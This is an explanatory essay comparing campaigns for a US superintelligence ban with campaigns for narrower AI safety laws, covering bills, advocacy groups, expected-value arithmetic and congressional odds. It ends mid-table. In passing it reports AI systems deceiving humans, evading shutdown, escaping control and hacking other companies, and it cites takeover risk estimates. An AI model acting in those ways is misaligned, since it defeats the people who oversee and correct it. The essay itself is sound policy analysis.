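# Campaigning for a superintelligence ban or for narrower AI safety laws: the strategic arguments

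## What each side is asking legislators to do

Campaigners in the United States, Britain and elsewhere are asking legislators to act on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Some want the law to ban the most powerful systems, or at least pause work on them. Others campaign for bills that require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents, undergo audits and protect whistleblowers, partly because such bills are more likely to pass. Both groups include people who take the danger very seriously, and some people want both kinds of law, so the dispute is about which to campaign for.

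The more sweeping demand is for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as theoretical, a stage beyond "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. Some in the industry think AGI is close. OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

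The word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second, official meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so a White House paper on super intelligence may be about any AI product.

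### A range of demands

A legislature has several other options between a transparency rule and a permanent prohibition. The table orders them roughly by how much development they would stop.

| Demand | What it does | When work stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bill | Puts limited duties on developers, such as publishing safety plans | Never | California's SB 53 (2025) |
| Compulsory testing | Makes developers submit their systems to government tests | When a developer stays out of the tests | S. 2938, US Senate |
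| Reserve power | Lets officials order a halt or shutdown later | If a stated danger appears | Shutdown orders under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Data-centre moratorium | Forbids new computing capacity | Gradually, as capacity runs short | S. 4214, US Senate |
| Pause | Halts work above some threshold for a time | At once, until a date or until rules are in place | The same Act's halt above 10^25 operations |
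| Ban | Prohibits superintelligence, permanently or until stated conditions are met | Before a system reaches the forbidden level | The same Act's permanent prohibition |

California's law is the clearest example of a narrow bill. It requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. Developers that comply can still train models of any size. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 on federal oversight of frontier models, is a more ambitious measure of this kind now before Congress (BillTrack50, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

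Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal go further in S. 2938. Their bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to the summary on Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. Testers would attack AI systems with methods as sophisticated as those that real "jailbreakers" use to get past a model's safeguards. The department would also develop containment protocols and help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill does not ban any level of capability, but it would make it very expensive for a developer to release a system without taking part in the programme.

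A reserve power lets the government intervene in AI development only once something goes wrong. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes one. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department the act would create could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. OpenAI and Anthropic are open to the general idea, having endorsed a government mechanism to slow the industry down, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

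Legislators can also restrict data centre construction. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. The bill would stop new AI data centres until national safeguards exist. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists safeguards covering the safety of AI products, workers' share of the economic gains, electricity prices and the environment. Developers could meanwhile keep training models in existing data centres. A moratorium of this kind is therefore an indirect measure against superintelligence, and some of the strongest supporters of a superintelligence ban refuse to support it.

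### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known early demand for a halt, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The leading developers carried on training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

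In October 2025 the same institute published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to stay in force until two conditions are met: scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in".

The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have ended whether or not anyone had learned to control the systems, whereas the prohibition proposed in 2025 would last until its two conditions are met, which may never happen. The 2023 limit, set at GPT-4, would have applied to the next commercial product of every large laboratory. The *Statement* covers a kind of system that nobody claimed to have built, so a signatory can support it without objecting to any AI then on sale, which probably makes it easier to sign. Whoever writes the law would still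 have to decide who certifies a scientific consensus, how to measure public buy-in, and how close to superintelligence a company may come before the prohibition applies.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took up the drafting in 2026. They announced their bill on 3 September, and Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Both bills were still in committee after the November elections.

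The sponsors want the ban itself to be permanent, which is more than the *Statement* asks for. The bill would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines by both performance beyond the human level and the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would also prohibit owning or funding such a system, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

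The Sanders-Casar bill would restrict more than superintelligence itself. Casar highlighted a clause against systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples of these are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, cites acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. Read strictly, the clause could therefore cover models that exist today.

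The pause is a separate provision with its own trigger. It applies to "advanced" systems, meaning those whose training took at least 10^25 operations, or elementary calculations. Regulators use this count as a rough measure of capability, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, The Standard reports, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. On that description, people could keep using the large models already on the market, but the companies could not improve them.

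The pause would begin at once, with no fixed end date, and last until the department is fully staffed and has set the required safety rules. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and the president filled its posts. A president who opposed the law and left the posts empty would prolong the pause.

A licensing system would follow the pause. Stan writes that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. A board of experts would advise the department. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities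 and the destruction of any superintelligence built illegally. Much of this could be a separate bill without the ban. The Act in effect combines a prohibition, a pause, a licensing system and a reserve power, so someone may support only some of these parts.

The penalties vary with the offender's role:

- Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". HK01 describes it as loss of the right to operate, forced dissolution and forfeiture of assets.
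- Company decision-makers, and individuals with no company behind them, face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they violate the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide.
- Employees who do not make the decisions could lose the right to work in the AI industry for 10 years, HK01 reports.

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

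An American ban would not bind laboratories in China or any other country. The sponsors partly address this in their press release, republished as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which commits the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department, but the domestic pause would begin without them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without a deal abroad. Sanders responded to the general worry about China in an Associated Press interview that appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear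 treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, during the Cold War.

The sponsors also argue that the companies have already accepted the principle behind the bill. Sanders's office says that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 they would halt development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that none of the three has acted on these commitments and that the bill would hold them to their promises.

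### Who asks for what

ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain and the United States, makes the simplest demand, a global prohibition on developing superintelligence. It argues that the only way to avert the risk of extinction is for nobody, including American companies and foreign governments, to build it. Since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff, and it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages urging their representatives to support a prohibition. It does not support policies that leave the extinction risk unchanged, such as data-centre moratoriums. Its stated position therefore rules out supporting the first of Sanders's two bills but matches the central aim of the second, although many voters would see the bills as parts of one programme. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which reported on a proposed British ban, ControlAI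 says it is working with legislators elsewhere to introduce similar ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has been among the longest at work on how to control superintelligent machines, wants an international agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence. Its researchers have drafted one that would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of the chips they use. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in 2023, asks for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. In practice the three groups' demands are similar. They differ mainly in whether they call the halt a prohibition or a pause, and in how much of today's development it would affect.

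Other organisations put most of their work into narrower laws. Encode co-sponsored California's SB 53 and, before it, SB 1047, a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies for federal testing and safety standards and has fought preemption, the displacement of state AI laws by a federal one. Such groups mostly work on the wording of particular bills, and a legislator can agree with most of what they ask without holding any view on superintelligence.

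The Future of Life Institute has supported both a ban and narrower laws. It published the 2023 letter and the 2025 *Statement*, and supported SB 1047 in between. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also supported SB 1047 and later signed the *Statement*. Some politicians combine the demands too. Common Dreams reports that before Casar introduced the ban, he led dozens of lawmakers in pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their safety lapses. A transparency law would make this kind of disclosure routine. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wrote on X after the November elections that the Democrats should start on "day 1" with a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence.

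Others share the fear of superintelligence without backing the proposed ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse their bill and asked for "a more measured approach". Yet three weeks earlier he had called on Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement to end the AI race, which would be a larger undertaking than any of the narrow bills.

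### What the two sides disagree about

Legislators can support all of these proposals. A senator could vote for incident reporting in the spring and for a ban in the autumn. But campaigners have to choose what to ask for, because they have limited money, a limited number of meetings with legislators and perhaps one sentence that the public will remember.

Both sides agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about where effort should go, largely because they expect different consequences from each campaign. Someone who thinks the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an excellent law may still campaign for audits, believing that Congress will pass them and that the auditors will find the evidence for stricter rules. Others may campaign for the ban even though they think audits are useful, because they believe legislators who never hear the larger demand will treat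 audits as the strictest reasonable measure. Views on the danger also matter, since a person who expects superintelligence within two or three years has less use for a law that works slowly. But two people with identical forecasts could still choose different campaigns because they disagree about how legislatures behave.

The Trump administration opposes both a superintelligence ban and narrower safety laws. It treats AI as a race with China, and Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licensing before new models are released. The administration's alternative is an accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord,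 Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promise internal controls, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations, an arrangement the president called "self-policing". These measures resemble those in narrow safety bills, but the accord does not make them legally binding. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, but Trump can still veto an audit bill or a ban.

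## Weighing the odds of passage against the effect of the law

A campaigner choosing between an audit bill and a ban has to compare a likely law that would do a little good with an unlikely law that might do a great deal. People on both sides make this comparison with the same rough calculation, often without writing it down:

*value of a campaign = (added chance of passage × reduction in risk if the law passes) + effects on other laws*

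The first term is how much the campaign adds to the bill's chance of passing, which can differ greatly from the total chance. Campaigning for a bill that Congress would pass anyway achieves nothing, while a ban with a 2% chance may be worth campaigning for if the campaign accounts for half of that chance. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, applies the same reasoning to slowing AI in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks that even if failure is likely, whether to try should depend on how much the work raises the probability of success, what success would be worth, and what the same effort could achieve elsewhere.

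### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20%. A narrow bill would lower it by 0.2 percentage points if passed, and a campaign would raise the bill's chance of passage by 10 points. The campaign would then lower the expected probability of catastrophe by 0.02 points. A ban would lower the probability by 10 points, to 10%. A ban campaign with the same budget would match the narrow campaign if it raised the ban's chance of passage by just 0.2 points, a fiftieth as much, because the ban would remove fifty times as much risk.

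The break-even point moves if the two bills affect each other. A ban campaign might frighten off some of the narrow bill's supporters and lower its chance of passing by 5 points. That loss is worth 0.01 points, so the ban campaign has to deliver 0.03 instead of 0.02, and its break-even point rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Or the narrow law might make a later ban more likely, for instance by creating an agency that could enforce one. If passing the law adds 2 points to a later ban's chance, the law is worth another 0.2 points (2% of 10). That doubles its value and raises the break-even point from 0.2 to 0.4.

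The table gives these results and a few more, all in percentage points.

| Change to the example | Value of the narrow campaign | Chance the ban campaign must add to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Ban campaign costs the narrow bill 5 points of passage | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Narrow law adds 2 points to a later ban's chance | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Both of these | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Narrow law takes 2 points off a later ban's chance | 0 | 0 |
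| Narrow law lowers the risk by 1 point, not 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ban lowers the risk by 1 point, not 10 | 0.02 | 2 |

The fifth row describes legislators who pass an audit bill and then consider the matter closed. If this lowers a later ban's chance of passing by only 2 percentage points, it cancels everything the audits achieve, and a larger drop would make the narrow law harmful on balance. Small effects on later laws can therefore outweigh a narrow law's direct effect.

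The overall level of danger may not change how the two laws compare. Someone who puts the risk at 2% instead of 20% might cut the estimated effect of both laws tenfold, but the ban would still do fifty times as much as the narrow law and the break-even point would stay at 0.2. The level of danger does matter if a ban has drawbacks that stay the same however dangerous AI is, such as delayed medical research. If those drawbacks are equivalent to 1 point of risk, a ban that removes 10 points has a net benefit of 9 points, and a ban that removes 1 point has none.

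### ControlAI's estimate

Unusually, ControlAI has published odds for its own campaign. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate the chance of winning an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. These odds are for a ban that the United States and China both join, or that a coalition is strong enough to impose on countries outside it, not for Congress passing the Sanders-Casar bill.

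If the money raises the chance of a ban by the full 10 points and such a ban lowers the risk by 10 points, the campaign lowers the risk by an expected 1 point, fifty times as much as the narrow campaign in the example. The ban campaign would still match the narrow one if ControlAI had overestimated its chances fiftyfold. But this comparison favors the ban campaign too much, because $50 million a year would also pay for a much larger narrow campaign than most groups can run.

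The authors say they produced the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling", after considering six barriers. Among other things, the organisation must keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, superintelligence must become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries, and the governments that take up the ban must understand what it is for. If the chance of clearing each barrier, given success at the ones before, is 68%, the overall chance is about 10%. At 50% each it is 1.6%, and at 30% each it is 0.07%, which is below the example's break-even point. None of these three guesses about the chance of clearing each barrier is obviously unreasonable.

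The essay first appeared on the forum LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a title the authors later changed. Readers there objected to the estimate, and one asked why the larger budget should give 30% and not 3%, 0.3% or 0.003%. An author replied that two of them had independently guessed similar figures. He had started by multiplying together the odds of clearing each barrier, but stopped because an estimator can make the product as low as he likes by adding barriers. His concern about that method is fair, but two colleagues who share a plan and a set of experiences are not much of a check on each other.

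Miotti and colleagues also expect a small budget to achieve a lot. They write that American campaigns over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side is fighting the other, whereas almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. This reasoning holds for people who accept that superintelligence could kill them, but a company or administration that rejects that premise has as much reason to fight a ban as it has to fight any other costly regulation.

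### Beliefs that change the answer

Some supporters of a ban think narrow laws remove almost none of the risk. Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, argues that only global coordination to stop or slow progress, combined with mass awareness of the dangers, deals with all the threats. One defender of ControlAI's plan on LessWrong, convinced that everyone will die without a global ban, said that getting one absolutely requires mass awareness, and declined to decide by adding up the probabilities of particular events. But people who think only a ban would be enough still have to find the best way to get it, and a transparency law would be valuable to them if it made a later ban more likely, even if they thought transparency useless in itself.

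Even if political action could greatly reduce the risk from AI, the most ambitious demand is not necessarily the best one to campaign for. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the scenario with the most political will and 75% in the one with almost none. If a law achieved that entire 68-point reduction, a campaign for it would match the expected benefit of the example's narrow campaign by raising the law's chance of passing by just 0.03 percentage points. But Greenblatt also considers how likely each scenario is, and concludes that most effort should go into plans that need much less political support.

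The time left before superintelligence mainly affects the narrow law's indirect benefits. In the example, a narrow law that added 2 points to a later ban's chance raised the break-even point to 0.4. If Congress has only an even chance of acting on that opening in time, the 2 points become 1 and the break-even point falls to 0.3. A short deadline is also a problem for the ban, because campaigners have to persuade a legislature and perhaps several foreign governments before the same date.

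The value of a ban also depends on how long it would hold. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries controlling access to computing power could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years. He is much less sure beyond that, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an outlaw developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up a little over two years into a pause. He also believes the first few years would be the most useful for safety research, so a ban that eventually failed could still be worth having. If such a ban delivered 5 of the 10 points in the example, the break-even point would double to 0.4.

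### Whether a ban could do harm

The discussion so far has assumed that a ban would be better than nothing, but it may not be. Carlsmith illustrates a race between two countries with made-up risks of extinction: 50% if your own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. On those numbers, a country that would have won the race raises the risk by 10 percentage points if it stops alone and lowers it by 40 if its rival stops too. A ban therefore reduces the risk on average only if the rival has more than a 20% chance of joining. A 40% chance gives the 10-point reduction used in the example above. The Sanders-Casar bill's domestic pause would begin before any foreign agreement, so the case for the bill depends heavily on what one expects China to do.

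Legislators might also pass a worse law than the one campaigners asked for. Holden Karnofsky, then a prominent funder of AI safety work, warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that advocating a pause might lead to a partial one, in which some countries halt and many researchers move elsewhere. Development would then continue, possibly under less careful developers. A campaigner should therefore judge the campaign by all the laws it might produce.

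Even a well-enforced ban has drawbacks. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a halt worldwide could concentrate power dangerously, especially if one country did so through military dominance. He is less worried about domestic regulation, since an agency can approve or forbid AI systems without building any itself. Progress that built up during the ban could also arrive in a rush once it is lifted, before society has had a chance to adapt.

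A ban would also delay the benefits of superintelligence. If a safe version could cure diseases and prevent other disasters, people would die while waiting for it. Carlsmith uses figures of 0.75% a year for an average person's risk of death and 0.1% a year for the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. He calculates that even if superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds a reduction of that size easy to believe for each of the first few years, but not for decades. He reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today, would accept a slowdown of a few years at most. These arguments favour a pause over the permanent prohibition that Sanders and Casar propose. They also count against keeping a ban until scientists reach an extremely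 high standard of certainty, because each extra year delays the benefits further and perhaps brings less progress on safety.

All these harms occur only if a ban passes, so a campaigner should multiply them, like the benefits, by the chance of passage that the campaign adds. But harm from the campaign itself occurs even if the bill fails. In the example, a ban campaign at its break-even point lowers the risk by 0.02 points, so a backlash that raised the risk by the same amount would cancel the benefit.

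Some readers who discussed *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* feared this effect. One argued that warnings about AI had already led Elon Musk to help start OpenAI, and that politicians who came to see AI as a superweapon would race to build it. An author replied that entrepreneurs start companies anyway, and that governments, where many people share in decisions, should be more cautious once properly informed. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" seems to weaken both predictions. It suggests that a leader can take the technology very seriously and still want to race, but also that campaigners would not be giving Washington the idea. Another reader argued that calling a plan "worth a shot" makes sense when the worst outcome is wasted effort, but much less sense when the plan could do serious damage.

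### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Nobody can tell whether a campaign has raised a ban's chance of passage by 0.2 percentage points or 0.02. If humanity's survival is at stake, a supporter can justify almost any campaign by choosing a slightly larger number. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on estimates of the danger itself, and the chance that one campaign changes a vote in Congress is no easier to estimate.

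Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward at minute odds. Elliott Thornley shows in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026) why it is inadequate to reply, as many do, that the danger from AI is not minute. He imagines a stranger who wants your wallet and says that, without it, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to hell. The danger in the story is 50%, but the chance that handing over the wallet would help is still negligible. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely must likewise show that a particular campaign has a reasonable chance of averting it.

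Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely and sensibly act on chances of about one in a million. Pilots train for engine failures they will probably never experience, and citizens vote in elections that one ballot is very unlikely to decide. At its break-even point, the ban campaign in the example has a 1 in 500 chance of changing whether the ban passes, and so a 1 in 5,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is far above one in a million. A reader of his essay pointed out, however, that the figures for elections rest on well-understood models and those for asteroid strikes on long observation of the sky, while other small probabilities are more or less made up. A ban campaign's odds are also more or less made up. Lewis agreed that poor evidence matters, but would deal with it by lowering the estimate and then taking the lower figure seriously.

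The estimates for the narrow campaign are not much more reliable. Past bills give some guide to whether an audit law can pass, but nobody has measured how much audits reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the 0.2 points in the example are invented, like the other figures. A campaigner who rejects the calculation for the ban cannot fairly rely on it for the audits.

People can still argue sensibly about the relative size of effects and whether they help or harm. For example, they can ask whether a ban would do ten times as much as an audit law or a thousand times as much, and whether loudly demanding a ban makes moderate bills easier or harder to pass. The history of other laws is relevant to some of these questions, though it cannot supply a precise probability. The calculation also helps campaigners find where they disagree. If two of them differ only about whether a ban would hold, they can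 stop arguing about the danger of superintelligence.

### When the two demands compete

A common argument against working on narrow bills is that the same people could be doing something more valuable. This objection is serious when campaigns for a ban and for narrower laws need the same scarce resources. Miotti and colleagues report that about one member of staff handled five months of ControlAI's briefings in Congress. Time spent on whistleblower protection in such a meeting leaves less time for discussing extinction risk. ControlAI used to run several kinds of campaign, including one against deepfakes, but has worked only on superintelligence since the end of 2024. It now regards staff time spent promoting other AI issues, such as job losses, as a failure.

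Public attention is scarce too. ControlAI assumes that people need to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. On its cautious estimate, $16 million of advertising a year would reach every American adult about three times, too few for them to remember even one message. If ControlAI concentrated on a tenth of adults, it could reach each of them about 30 times, enough to add a second message. It would still prefer to repeat the first, because it expects each further viewing to make people more likely to raise the subject or change their vote, though it acknowledges that no academic research supports this.

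Endorsing a bill takes much less work than campaigning for it. A group that spends nearly all its time on a ban can write a statement supporting a transparency bill in an afternoon, and an organisation that drafts audit bills can sign a call for prohibition just as quickly. If the statement raised the narrow bill's chance of passage even slightly, it would probably be worth the effort. The argument that supporting one measure takes away from another has little force here, unless the narrow bill would displace something stronger. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would do that, and so might an audit bill that took the only committee slot available for AI legislation that year.

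The two campaigns also compete less because they need different skills. A lawyer who is good at negotiating the wording of an incident-reporting clause may be a poor organiser of rallies, and would contribute less to a ban campaign than the general calculation suggests. Money is easier to move between campaigns than skills are, so donors face the choice most directly, but they can split their money between the two. By ControlAI's own estimates, the first $50 million a year raises the probability of success by 10 percentage points and the next $450 million by only another 20, less than a quarter as much per dollar. A large donor who believed those figures might provide the first $50 million and still find narrow bills a better use of the rest.

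## Which bills have passed, and what they gave up to pass

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a superintelligence ban nor any of the leading narrow bills on frontier AI. California and New York had passed narrow laws, but only after their governors refused stronger ones. The claim that small demands pass more easily is therefore better supported in the states than in Congress.

### How a federal bill dies

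Members of Congress introduce far more bills than they can vote on. In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), they introduced more than 16,000, and 274 became law, less than 2%. That rate is a poor forecast for any single bill, because sponsors introduce many bills to make a point, without expecting a vote, and often file the same text in both chambers. The odds are much better than 2% if party leaders want the bill and much worse if only its sponsor does.

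Most bills die in committee, where the chair decides whether to hold a vote. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on compulsory testing, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists only one cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who joined in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, suggested that Blackburn might have enough influence as a subcommittee chair to get the bill considered, but warned that industry opposition might stop it.

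A bill that clears committee still needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders control. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress. It never became law, and in September 2026 they were still working on a successor. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Thune was unsure whether the new bill would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI measure to reach a vote in that session, because time was short and the party had other priorities.

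In the Senate, 60 of the 100 senators must normally vote to end debate before a bill can go to a final vote. Some AI-related bills can get that many votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so a safety duty on AI developers would be hard to include.

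The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A united Democratic Party can pass a bill through the House by itself, but it needs four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, it would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

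Bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress expire. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors of both the ban and the narrow bills will have to introduce them again.

### Provisions that pass inside larger bills

Congressional leaders also pass many measures without a separate vote by attaching them to large bills that members feel unable to reject, such as the yearly defence authorisation. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up federal coordination of AI research, became law as part of the defence bill for 2021. Trump vetoed that bill over other matters, and both chambers overrode him. The same text might never have reached the floor as a separate bill, let alone survived a veto.

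In late 2026 members were trying this route for controls on chip exports. A scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China had alarmed both parties, and Lau and colleagues report that House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both wanted chip restrictions in the year-end defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. It would severely restrict one of the world's most valuable companies, yet it seemed to have better prospects at the time than any of the bills on safety plans and audits, because it had both leaders' support and could be attached to the defence bill.

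Attaching a provision to a large bill does not guarantee that it will pass. In 2025 the House added a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. But the practice complicates the usual argument about small demands. A short duty to report incidents is easier to attach to a defence bill than a new cabinet department, which gives narrow bills an advantage that the 2% figure does not reflect. However, campaigners with a small demand cannot use this route without support from congressional leaders, and leaders can find room for a large provision if they want it enough.

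### Where the ban stands

The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, The Standard reports, and the Senate version went to Commerce, which already had S. 2938. The bill's best-known backers are on the left of the Democratic Party and include Sanders, Casar, Yassamin Ansari, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna of California, who cosponsored it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the bill as gaining momentum after the elections but says it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support it.

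Most published forecasts of the bill's passage are in words rather than numbers, and most are discouraging. When the sponsors unveiled it, the Los Angeles Times carried an Associated Press report that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on even less sweeping rules. The elections have since removed one of the two reasons for that judgement. The other is President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He could veto a ban or press Republican senators to filibuster it.

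The Democratic leaders have not adopted the ban either. Its sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if the party won Congress. But in September, Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, cited Representative Lori Trahan's much narrower FRONTIER Act as an example of his party's work on AI. A month after the elections, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could make it into a final law. The leading proposals it lists are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules. It treats the ban separately, as Sanders's own proposal.

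Sanders intends to introduce the bill again in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Parts of it may have a better chance of passing separately. Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement (building better versions of themselves) until federal safeguards exist. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has a framework that would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and create an independent safety agency. Each would still be among the strictest AI laws in the world, and the same president could veto it.

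Some campaigners expect the politics to change suddenly. In December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement and with a budget of at least a million dollars. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that even people who want no regulation can see that their position is untenable, and that once it breaks it will "break dramatically". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI down, which gives his prediction a little support. If he is right, today's odds are a poor guide to a ban's chances in 2028, and a bill already drafted and criticized would be more useful than one written in a hurry.

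### The narrow federal bills

Narrow AI safety bills have so far made about as much formal progress in Congress as the superintelligence ban, though their supporters often describe them as the realistic option.

| Bill | Main demand | Known support | Last reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
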